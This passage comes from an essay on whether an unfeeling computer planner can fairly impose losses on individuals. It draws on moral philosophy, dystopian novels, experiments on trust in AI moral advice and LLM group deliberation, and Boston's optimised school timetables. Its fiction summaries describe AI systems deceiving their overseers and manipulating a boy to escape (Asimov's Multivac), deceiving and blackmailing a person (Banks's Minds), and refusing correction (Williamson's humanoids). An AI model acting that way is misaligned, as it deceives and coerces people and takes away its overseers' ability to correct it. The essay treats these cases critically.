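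The man with the silly grin is a harder case because he no longer reports any loss. Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we pity people who have lost their reason even if they laugh and sing. We imagine being in their condition while still able to judge it, so we feel an anguish that they do not. A planner that scored people by how happy they say they are would record the operation as a gain. It could avoid this mistake without feeling sympathy if it also counted whether the man would have agreed to the operation beforehand.

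In *This Perfect Day* almost nobody can answer that question. Monthly drug treatments keep everyone content, so hardly anyone objects, and at about 62 people die of an overdose that they believe is a natural death. The hero, Chip, becomes fully awake only after an earthquake delays his treatment. A warm-hearted official would learn no more than UniComp does from people who have taken the drugs since childhood. Even a benevolent planner could destroy its own evidence this way if it found calming people easier than avoiding harm to them.

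### Caring about the loss

A planner can know exactly what the driver loses and still not care. Hume thought reasoning by itself never makes anyone care. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right, a planner without passions might seem to have no motive to spare the driver, or to plan anything.

A computer can pursue a goal its designers gave it. A program that minimises drivers' lost hours will keep searching for shorter routes without pitying anybody. Hume's argument that reason alone cannot motivate action applies to the designers, since someone had to care about lost hours before they could become part of the goal.

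Immanuel Kant gave the best-known example of help without sympathy in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagined a kind man whose own grief has left him with no sympathy for others. The man still helps people in need, but only out of duty, and Kant thought his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time. The driver would surely prefer this man's help to pity from someone who does nothing.

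The example supports an unfeeling planner less than it seems to. Kant's benefactor understands that he has a duty, while a computer's actions may match a duty without coming from one. Kant also thought sympathy was useful. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful feelings they have there can move them to do what the thought of duty might not. A computer doesn't need this advice if it checks every driver's hours each night, including the distressing cases. But if a driver's hardship doesn't show up in his hours, someone would have to go and find him.

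The German sociologist Max Weber wanted officials to work *sine ira et studio*, without hatred or passion. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he argued that bureaucracy works best when official business excludes love, hatred and everything else that nobody can calculate. Such an official gives the night shift to the next person on the list, regardless of whom he dislikes or who cried in his office. A computer could be more consistent than any official if its data and rules contain no prejudices.

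Weber praised people who carry out policy. In "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), he said that officials should conscientiously execute even an order they think wrong, while politicians must take a stand and answer personally for what they do. A computer that works through the rota does an official's job, but if it also decides how many of the driver's hours an extra hour for everyone else is worth, it does a politician's job, and Weber's argument for unfeeling officials no longer applies.

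In Levin's novel, people believe that a passionless computer holds both jobs, but Wei, one of the system's founders, is still alive and controls it from a luxurious city underneath UniComp. Just before he dies, he admits that he did it for the joy of being in control. The computer's lack of feeling causes harm only by making Wei hard to suspect. Because Wei isn't benevolent, the novel is poor evidence about a benevolent planner, but it is a good reason to ask who can change the planner's goal. The novel also shows the system's benefits, since the world under UniComp has no war or hunger and little disease.

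Asimov's Multivac cares about people's troubles, or at least suffers from them. It keeps records on every adult on Earth and uses them to predict crimes so that officials can prevent them. When it predicts an attempt to destroy Multivac itself, it links the crime to Joseph Manners, who has no such plan, and officials confine him to his house. His teenage son asks Multivac how to help him, and it gives the boy instructions that would shut Multivac down. It had named the father because its records list children under their parents. Officials stop the boy just in time. When one of them asks Multivac what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

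Feeling causes the harm in this story. Multivac has to take in everyone's misery, so it deceives its own officials and uses a frightened boy to escape. Bloom's distinction between empathy and compassion fits the case well. He defines compassion as concern for other people without sharing their pain, and he thinks that doctors and nurses who rely on empathy instead are likely to burn out. A planner for the whole world should therefore give weight to everyone's pain but should not be made to feel it.

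### Holding the planner back

Most people would expect an unfeeling planner to take too much, and *We* seems to show one doing so. The narrator, D-503, is an engineer building a spaceship for the United State. When he tests its motor, the blast kills about a dozen workers standing too close, and nobody stops work. D-503 notes that the dead were "hardly one hundred millionth part" of the state and describes pity as a result of "arithmetical ignorance".

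His arithmetic is wrong, because he has already given the population as ten million, and a hundred-millionth of that is a tenth of one person. He has also left out half of the calculation, since a utilitarian would ask what the deaths achieved. They achieved nothing, because someone could have told the workers to move away from the motor.

The state's official history is just as selective. D-503 laughs at earlier governments for punishing a single murder, which takes about fifty years from the total of human life, while letting people live in ways that took fifty million years from it. Yet a war that killed about four-fifths of humanity delights him, because the survivors are happy and the Earth looks clean. If he added up the lost years, as he tells others to do, he would have to call that war the worst crime in history.

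D-503 explains his reasoning elsewhere, when he weighs one person against the whole state, like a gram against a ton. He concludes that the state has rights while the person has only duties. Bentham's sum, by contrast, has no separate entry for the state. It counts only individuals, so losing twelve people lowers the total by their full share.

When D-503 dismisses the dead workers in *We*, he is so in love with I-330 that every firing of the motor sounds to him like a salute to her. The novel's planner, the Well-Doer, is a man rather than a machine. When D-503 finally meets him, he sees a bald man with drops of sweat on his head, who argues that a real, "algebraic" love for humanity must be inhuman. Bad reasoning and unchecked power explain most of what goes wrong in the novel, much more than lack of feeling does.

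The ending is the best evidence for the other side. The state orders an operation that removes people's imagination. After D-503 has it, he informs on the rebels and calmly watches I-330 being tortured. His love for her would probably have stopped him before the operation. But that love had protected only her, and the workers at the dock needed someone who would protect people he didn't love.

Smith thought sympathy was too weak to stop people from sacrificing strangers for their own benefit. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some sad remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Even so, he would never sacrifice a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Since his sympathy for them can't even keep him awake, Smith concluded that he must be held back by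 conscience, which lets us see our own conduct as an impartial spectator would.

A computer could apply an impartial rule without having a conscience, and it would never have an injury of its own to weigh against harm to others. But Adam Smith's impartial spectator decides what is fair by entering into the feelings of everyone concerned, including the resentment of the person harmed, rather than only by counting. Smith also criticized planners who arrange people like pieces on a chessboard and forget that each piece moves by itself. A planner that took resentment into account could at least be used to predict which of its actions people were likely to resist.

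Bernard Williams, the critic of "Government House utilitarianism", had a different reason for wanting those who govern to have feelings. In "Politics and Moral Character" (1978), he argued that only people who are reluctant to do nasty things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. A minister who feels nothing when he breaks a promise in an emergency will probably break the next one because it is convenient.

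A designer can copy part of this reluctance by adding a fixed penalty for each person a plan makes worse off. Suppose the computer is choosing between two rotas. The original delivery rota has a total of +89 hours. The second gives 80 people one hour each and takes nothing from anyone, for a total of +80. A planner that only adds up gains and losses will choose the original. With a penalty of 15 hours for each person made worse off, the original scores 74, so the planner will choose the second. It would still choose the original if the only alternative were to do nothing.

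Unlike a minister's reluctance, the 15 hours in the formula don't diminish with practice. But whoever maintains the formula can quietly reduce them to five, and the computer won't feel uneasy about it. A large enough gain will also outweigh them, as it sometimes outweighs decent people's scruples.

In Banks's novels, affection doesn't seem to be a dependable restraint either. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture wants to bring down a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through an enormously complicated game. It needs Gurgeh, one of its best players, to compete. A drone tempts him into cheating at another game, then blackmails him into going. The empire falls and Gurgeh comes home alive, but nobody ever tells him how thoroughly the Culture planned his part. The Minds are fond of people like Gurgeh, but they still deceive him, much as Calvin's Machines deceive their opponents.

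When the Minds do hold back, a shared rule seems to matter more than affection. They could read people's brains to learn exactly what each loss means to those people, but nearly all Minds refuse to do it without permission. In *Excession* (1996), the other Minds shun a ship that breaks this rule and call it by an obscene nickname. A computer without feelings could keep the same rule if someone built it in, but it would also need others who could catch and punish it for violations. The humanoids have no equals who could do this, and when Sledge tries to change the Prime Directive, they remove him from the planet.

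### Acknowledging the person who loses

Even if the planner measures the driver's loss correctly, gives it proper weight and causes no more of it than necessary, the driver may still feel that somebody owes him something. Williams explained this in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), arguing that when two obligations conflict and we rightly keep one, the other doesn't disappear and can leave us with a reason to apologise or make amends. The 15-hour deduction, by contrast, has no further effect once the planner has chosen a rota.

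Williams's best-known example, in "Moral Luck" (1976), is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him and tell him he isn't to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too readily. He should feel worse than a bystander because he is the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

A planner that feels no regret could still do much of what regret makes people do. It could tell the driver why it chose him, pay him, put him at the bottom of the list for next time and search for a rota that doesn't need him. Regret is most useful for this last step in "With Folded Hands". Once Sledge understands what he has done, he spends nearly fifty years trying to undo it, while the humanoids take their service to one planet after another. But a planner could review its past losses every month. Sledge took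 years to feel any regret, and by then the humanoids no longer let anyone correct them.

Some people would find all this hollow without feeling behind it. Late in *We*, D-503 longs for a mother who would see him as a piece of herself and not as the builder of a spaceship. She would hear what nobody else could, whether he was being crucified or driving in the nails. Zamiatin is describing a need that neither arithmetic nor any official can meet. Most people get such recognition from their families and friends, and a planner harms them far more by breaking up those relationships, as the United State does, than by failing to love them itself.

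Computers can already write sympathetic messages. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht reported in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that outside readers rated AI-written replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers. But Rubin and colleagues found in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) that people valued AI-written replies more if they believed a human had written them. A likely reason is that another person's attention is scarce. When a busy manager writes to the driver, the letter is evidence that his loss mattered enough for her to spend time on it. A computer can send a million such letters in a minute, so a letter from one is very weak evidence that his loss mattered.

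Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object even to machines that always do the right thing. Their paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) is about weapons that choose their own targets. They imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain race, and a sociopath who doesn't see harm to others as a reason not to do something. Both obey the laws of war and kill only legitimate targets. Most of us would still be uncomfortable about sending either of them, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this is because neither man acts for the right reasons. They think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't act for moral reasons at all.

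One can reply that the sociopath bothers us for reasons that don't apply to a machine. We suspect he will misbehave when nobody is watching, and his indifference to his victims seems insulting because he is a person like them. A computer that has no attitude to the driver can't hold him in contempt. The people who built the computer and put it in charge do have attitudes and reasons, and the driver can demand an explanation from them. The objection is also weaker when the machine assigns a delivery shift than when it kills someone.

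Véliz reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility. She argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they have no feelings, so it makes no sense to hold them to account. Her argument still allows planning by computer, but when the computer takes the driver's ten hours, some human being must bear the moral responsibility, just as Weber's politician answers for what his officials do.

The Culture's Minds are better at taking responsibility than at restraining themselves. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture admits that it set off a civil war that killed billions when it interfered in another civilisation to end its caste system. The Mind that runs the world where the novel takes place also feels guilty because, about eight hundred years earlier, as a warship, it destroyed inhabited worlds to keep them from an enemy. It still mourns the dead, and in the end it chooses to die.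 Its regret is moving and sincere, but it didn't save anyone on those worlds, and guilt of this kind didn't stop the Culture from causing the civil war.

A lost evening calls for much less regret than killing a child, as Williams's lorry driver did, or destroying whole worlds, as the Mind did. A supervisor who wept over every night shift would embarrass the driver who worked it. That driver probably wants an explanation, a few weeks off the rota and someone to complain to. If he has lost 1,000 hours, or missed a parent's last days, he has reason to expect more, including an apology. It should come from the people who chose the formula and kept using it, since they could have stopped.

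## Experiments: how people judge such decisions, and how AI systems make them

People may reject a planner's decision because a computer made it, even if the planner explains the decision and compensates the driver. Psychologists test this by describing the same decision to different people and changing only whether a human or a computer makes it.

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported experiments on morally serious decisions, such as those in medicine and war. *Robo-investment aversion*, a later paper on computers and investment, distinguishes their result from ordinary algorithm aversion, in which people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Bigman and Gray's participants thought humans should make moral decisions whether or not a machine had erred. According to Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors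 to be more utilitarian* (2025), the reason seems to be that people think AI has no inner experience.

If people resist machine decisions because they think machines lack minds, they should resist less when a machine seems to feel. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, describe an earlier experiment in which people watched clips of a trial and trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot showed empathy for the defendant. The appearance of feeling may be enough to win acceptance, whether or not real feeling matters. Giving a planner a kind voice could then make people more willing to accept it, even if it cost the driver just as many hours.

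The aversion also occurs when only money is at stake. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a paper on whether people can escape punishment by letting a machine act for them, cites a laboratory study by Gogoll and Uhl. Their participants strongly disliked delegating a task to an algorithm when the result affected someone else's earnings.

Specialists have doubts too. In *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025), 46 experts on self-driving cars discussed what a car should do if it can't avoid killing someone. Sixteen said that the car doesn't really make this decision, because it comes from outside the car, in most cases from the designers. Another expert worried that every car with the same software would do the same thing, whereas human drivers would each react differently. The same worry applies to the delivery rota, where a hundred supervisors with different prejudices would pick different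 drivers, but a single program may keep picking the same one. Interviews like these are good for collecting arguments but not for finding out how many experts accept them.

### Advice to sacrifice one person

Myers and Everett tested how people react when an adviser recommends harming one person for the good of others. They ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

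In the first study, 1,008 people read about dilemmas such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with six patients to a room with one soldier. They also read advice from either a human expert or an AI. Some advisers recommended killing for the greater good, and others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. People trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it in future and more inclined to blame anyone who followed it. The gap in trust was modest, with a standardised effect of 0.12 in this study and 0.29 in the second (about 0.3 counts as small to medium). On average, people still rated the AI's trustworthiness above the middle of the scale.

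Trust also depended on how the victim died. In the gas dilemma and a similar one, the death is a side effect of saving the others, and 70 per cent of people favoured the sacrifice. In other dilemmas, the death is the means of saving people, as when a man must smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find five others in hiding. Only 42 per cent favoured the sacrifice in these, and people trusted advisers less for recommending it. Much of this difference arose because people trust advisers who share their opinion. But when Myers and Everett allowed for agreement, people still trusted advisers who opposed the sacrifice slightly more, with an effect of 0.09.

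The second study, with 1,030 people, included a dilemma in which nobody dies. Janet, an engineer, can spend a week building houses for a charity or keep her mother company, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. On a scale from −3 to +3, people leaned towards staying with the mother by 1.28 points, but leaned against smothering the baby by only 0.23. They trusted advisers less when they recommended building the houses, although this difference disappeared once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice.

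People expect machines to favour the greater good. In the last study, a gunman tells James that a bomb will kill everyone in his office unless he kills a colleague at random. The 377 participants compared four advisers across versions of the story in which the killing would save either five people or a thousand. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent picked the one who always recommended the killing. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who always advised against it. They trusted him more than an adviser who opposed killing to save five people but recommended it to save a thousand, even though their own opinions matched both advisers about equally well. This is a problem for a planner that allows larger losses for larger gains, because it behaves like the less trusted of these two advisers.

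The expectation may also protect machines from blame. Myers and Everett cite a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, in which people blamed a robot less than a human for sacrificing one person to save several. In their own second study, a human adviser lost more trust than an AI did for recommending such a sacrifice, once they controlled for agreement. They suggest that an AI could therefore usefully raise options that humans are afraid to mention. But an official who wants to take the driver's ten hours could also avoid blame by letting the computer propose it. The difference in trust did not appear in the first study, so the evidence for it is thin.

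People's trust in an adviser also depends on its role. Myers and Everett describe a 2021 experiment, led by Everett, with 23,000 people in 22 countries. Participants had less trust in political leaders who supported harming some people for the greater good, for example by making everyone carry a tracing device during the pandemic. They had more trust in leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. A planner's job is closer to a political leader's than to a friend's, so people may welcome its impartiality and still object when it imposes losses.

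People may not want a planner to ignore totals. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, participants rated the moral acceptability of four rules for self-driving cars on a scale from 1 to 7. A hybrid rule averaged 5.0, a rule named after Rawls 4.3, a utilitarian rule 4.0 and an egoist rule 3.5. The rule explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so participants disagreed much more than these averages suggest.

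### When the aversion shrinks

Good performance can outweigh the preference for humans. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed about 9,000 Americans pairs of imaginary decision-makers. Some decided which defendants to keep in jail before trial, and others decided who got a bank loan. Each profile gave the rate of crimes or unpaid loans resulting from the decision-maker's mistakes and the percentages of white and minority people wrongly jailed or refused a loan.

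When people chose between a human and an algorithm that performed equally well on average, they chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for jail decisions and 4.3 points more often for loans. In the jail scenario, an algorithm could overcome this disadvantage if its crime rate was at least eight points lower than that of an otherwise identical judge. But about a third of respondents in that scenario believed that algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time.

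The experiment also measured how people weigh losses to individuals against losses to society. In the jail scenario, each extra percentage point of crime made people 1.1 points less likely to choose a decision-maker. Each extra point of wrongful detention made them 0.6 points less likely to do so if the defendants were white and 0.8 if they belonged to a minority. Bansak and Paulson conclude that people are most sensitive to losses to society. But an extra point of wrongful detention for both groups lowers the likelihood by 1.4 points, more than an extra point of crime does. The same is true of loans, where the figures are 6.2 for harm to individuals in both groups and 4.3 for the loss to society. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that splitting wrongful detention into two rates may affect the comparison, and that the crime rate isn't directly comparable with the others. The results therefore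 don't show that people would accept more harm to individuals for a larger benefit to society.

The aversion may also be weaker when less is at stake. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people avoided algorithms more often when a decision had more serious consequences. They call this a tragedy because, when the algorithm is more reliable, people reject it most often where mistakes do the most damage. Bansak and Paulson's results fit this pattern, since people preferred humans less strongly for decisions about loans than about jail, though the two scenarios also differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, a computer that assigns delivery shifts should meet less resistance than one that sentences criminals.

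A 2026 experiment suggests that the seriousness of a decision also changes how people want a machine to talk. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao published the study in *Computers in Human Behavior* as "Not warm or cold, but appropriate", and Dolan (2026) describes it in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. They had 447 people in China, mostly young and well educated, chat with a program about personal stress for about six minutes. The program was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. It then gave scripted advice on a dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the good of others or refusing to cause harm.

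When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to trust the warm program more. In life-or-death dilemmas, they credited the formal program with more moral understanding and feeling, especially if it recommended the sacrifice. Neither style had much effect by itself. People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to a program that accepted the sacrifice than to one that refused, perhaps because they thought it cared about the people it saved. Dolan gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much a designer could gain by changing a planner's tone. Still, the trust result suggests that a cold, official letter is the wrong way to tell a driver about a harm as small as losing one evening.

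Watamura and colleagues found no preference for humans. They asked people in Japan to act as jurors in a murder case and to choose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale. The judge and an AI always gave opposite recommendations. In the first experiment, whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no detectable difference. This held for a woman who had killed her violent husband and for one who, fed up with her chronically ill husband, had killed him, although people were much more lenient towards the first. A second experiment, about a man who had killed his terminally ill mother, gave the same result.

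This result is weaker evidence of trust in AI than it looks, because jurors who ignored both recommendations and judged the case for themselves would have produced the same result. The first experiment also excluded 948 of its 1,735 participants because they failed questions that checked whether they had read the case.

### A rule that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested a computer as the designer of an economic rule. They had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each round, players received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then determined how to divide it.

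Suppose one player gets 10 coins and the other three get 2 each. If everyone invests everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4, so the rich player loses 3.6 coins and the others gain 4.4 each, as in a small version of the delivery rota. A "libertarian" rule, which returns 1.6 coins for every coin invested, would give the rich player 16 coins and the others 3.2 each. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays people according to the share of their own coins that they invest. If everyone invests everything, each player gets 6.4, as in the equal split, but if the rich player invests nothing, that player gets nothing from the fund.

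Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. A learning program then tested rules on these virtual players and adjusted the rules to win as many votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a bonus round.

| Rival | Voters | Share preferring the program's rule |
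|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training | 244 | 63.3% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who invested less than about half their coins. But when the starting amounts were most unequal, it received only 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to count as a win or a defeat.

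The fourth rival in the table is the most informative about small losses. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way, except that its virtual players acted only to increase their own earnings. When the starting amounts were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players and little to the rich one. The rich player soon stopped investing, and the poorer players suffered too, although paying them had seemed an easy way to win a majority. In the example, if the rich player keeps all ten coins, the liberal egalitarian rule can pay the others only 3.2 each instead of 6.4.

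The rich player had some protection because the others needed those ten coins and the player could withhold them. A driver who depends on the planner for his job may have no such power. On the rota, 99 people would gain by always sending the same driver, and a program that learned to win votes might propose doing so. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the program's goal. They also say that their results don't support government by AI, and they want elected people to decide whether to adopt a rule.

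In a later experiment, reported in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster and colleagues, 2024), players received resources from a common pool and chose how much to give back. This time the planner's goal was to maximise the players' total return, as a utilitarian would, yet it learned a policy under which they made roughly equal gains. The policy was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to players who had failed to contribute. Here too, the planner needed people's cooperation, which may explain why maximising the total didn't lead it to sacrifice anyone.

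The researchers studied what the program had learned and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain. This rule performed about as well as the original and was more popular with the players. A planner may therefore be able to publish its rule without losing much efficiency.

### Language models, alone and in groups

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can also judge whether a sacrifice is acceptable. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and QwQ. Working alone, each model first rated the harmful option from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Afterward, each copy gave a final rating in private.

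Groups of models accepted harm more readily than single models. The effect came from dilemmas in which someone harms a victim directly, such as by pushing a person to their death to save five others. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8. It did not significantly change ratings when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch. The next table converts the estimate for each model into odds.

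| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group, compared with alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 times (reliable only in groups of three) |

Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. A 2025 study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that this happens because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The reasons seem to vary among the models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences, though this result was barely statistically significant. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, so a planner built from them might cause more harm without doing more good.

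The researchers also report that discussion made the models more impartial between strangers and people close to them. This seems to conflict with their own figures, since five of the six estimates for individual models are in the opposite direction. The groups also had six rounds of discussion while the single models had none, so longer deliberation might explain part of the shift. A single model that argued with itself for six rounds might change in the same way.

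Developers of a planner made of several programs should test them together. If one program handles buses, another rotas and a third housing, each might reject a sacrifice on its own that all three would approve after a discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenting voice to such groups. Their results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The models also only rated actions, and they might act differently when running a real rota.

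### From deaths to lost evenings

Only three of these thirteen pieces of research deal with small losses throughout. They are Gogoll and Uhl's study of delegation and the two games with learned rules. Four more include some milder cases:

- Myers and Everett's dilemma about the lonely mother
- Zhang and Zhao's dilemmas without a risk of death
- the less serious decisions that Filiz and colleagues compared with grave ones
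- a set of dilemmas that Keshmirian and colleagues took from real events, some of which involve harm short of death

In the last of these, groups of models were more accepting of both killing and lesser harms than single models were. The other six studies are about killing, prison, refused loans or similarly serious matters.

People do not necessarily accept sacrificing an evening for the greater good more readily than sacrificing a life. The lonely mother's loss is far smaller than the baby's, yet people opposed it more strongly, probably because they were thinking of what a daughter owes her mother rather than the size of the loss. The driver may likewise care less about the ten hours than about a promise that he would have Fridays off.

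Dilemmas about death also leave out most of what makes a minor harm acceptable. Nobody can compensate the soldier in the gas-filled room or give him an easier week afterwards, and the victims can't take turns bearing the harm. The adviser who refuses to kill can appeal to a rule that nearly everyone accepts, but there is no comparable rule against making someone lose an evening. The stories also state exactly what will happen, whereas a planner has to estimate how much the driver will lose. To find out what people think of the delivery rota, researchers would have to vary the size of the loss, the payment and the number of times the same person has already lost out.

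### What approval can justify

If a survey did all this and most people approved of the rota, that would be good evidence that they would cooperate. Cooperation matters because a plan can fail if people withdraw, as the rich player did in the investment game. The survey could also help set numbers that no theory supplies, such as how large a gain to others should justify a given loss, and a public vote on such a number is easier to defend than a programmer's guess.

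Surveys are not a very reliable source for these numbers, though, because the answers depend on how researchers ask. When Bansak and Paulson asked people in the jail scenario directly, 26 per cent named fairness between racial groups as their top priority and 20 per cent named a low rate of wrongful detention. But their choices gave more weight to reducing wrongful detention, since a cut of three percentage points in both groups mattered as much to them as closing a 20-point gap between the groups.

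Other people's approval also can't replace the consent of the person who loses. Ninety-nine people may sincerely approve of a rota that always gives the hundredth the unwanted shift, and a larger survey would only measure that majority more precisely. Most participants in these experiments were judging losses that would fall on somebody else. A fairer survey would ask people who have already worked the shift, or at least report their answers separately.

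Disapproval also doesn't prove that a planner is wrong. Myers and Everett point out that people sometimes trust advisers who aren't trustworthy, and that developers might make an AI's advice worse to make it more popular. People may distrust a computer that gives the night shift to the person who minds it least, and prefer a supervisor who gives it to whoever complains least. The experiments are also too short to show whether people would change their minds with experience. The investment game, for example, took players only 20 to 30 minutes.

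## Deployed systems: school timetables, thermostats and welfare debts

In most of these experiments, people judged invented losses. No computer has yet planned a whole society, but some systems with much narrower jobs have imposed real losses or come close to it. Of three well-documented examples, one drew up school timetables in Boston, another controlled air conditioning in Colorado, and a third looked for overpaid welfare benefits in Australia. None of the three is a pure case of a benevolent planner, because officials or managers chose the goals, which in Boston and Australia included saving money.

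### How Boston's program chose school hours

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) lists the faults of this timetable. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, and other research has linked such early starts to depression, obesity and traffic accidents among teenagers. A third of primary school pupils finished after 4:00, which could mean walking home in the dark. The timetable also favoured the well-off, since primary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

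A 1990 rule divided the schools into three groups and required the groups to trade start times every five years, so that they would share the bad hours. The district never enforced it, and in 2017 most schools still had their 1990 start times.

Changing the times by hand was difficult because the schools shared buses. One bus can serve two neighbouring schools if they start at 7:30 and 8:30, but not if both start at 8:30. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that moving a single school in 2016 unexpectedly raised costs by more than a million dollars. The district held a competition for a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas, who had earlier co-written *The Price of Fairness*, won it with Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute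 of Technology (MIT).

Their program scores a timetable by adding up penalties. Each school gets a penalty for its start time, such as a large one for a high school that opens at 7:30. Each pair of schools gets another, which is larger the worse their bus trips fit together. If school i starts at time tᵢ, the program looks for the timetable with the lowest total of

Σ a(i, tᵢ) + Σ b(i, tᵢ, j, tⱼ),

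where a is the penalty for one school and b is the penalty for a pair. Officials set the weights behind these penalties, so their priorities determine which timetable wins.

There are too many possible timetables to check them all, so the program starts with one and improves it in steps. It picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. In tests on artificial data, adjusting one school at a time gave nearly the best result, provided the program ran from several starting points.

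This method affects appeals because, once the program has finished, changing a single school's time cannot improve the score. A school that appeals for a better time is therefore asking for a plan that is no better, and probably worse, by the district's own measure.

After consulting residents, the district settled on four main aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for primary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to share good hours fairly. None of the four aims concerned how far a school's time would move.

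Parents' wishes counted for less, partly because they conflicted and were expensive to meet. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, drew on a survey of 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Starts between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one large primary school every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Bertsimas and his students calculated that each extra point on their satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

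### Who gained and who lost

The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and the district published the new times the next day. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the new times would have changed the hours of 85 per cent of schools, by a median of one hour, and saved 12 million dollars a year. Other estimates of the saving were as high as 18 million.

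Bertsimas and his students reported large gains for teenagers and for primary pupils who finished late. Two other sources reported how early starts at primary schools changed. *BPS Parent*, a newspaper column by Karp, the father of a pupil, gave the number of schools, and the public broadcaster WGBH (2017) gave the shares of pupils by race.

| Measure | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
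| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Primary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Primary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |
| White primary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Latino primary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black primary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, told parents that the new times were fairer because early starts would no longer depend on race. The last three rows support his claim, but all the shares rose as they became equal. A black child at primary school would have been more likely to start before 8:00 than under the old timetable.

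Ellen Goodman, a law professor, gives a more favourable comparison in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Across all ages, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white students did, the highest share of any group. Both comparisons can be right, because teenagers gained many of the good start times that young children lost.

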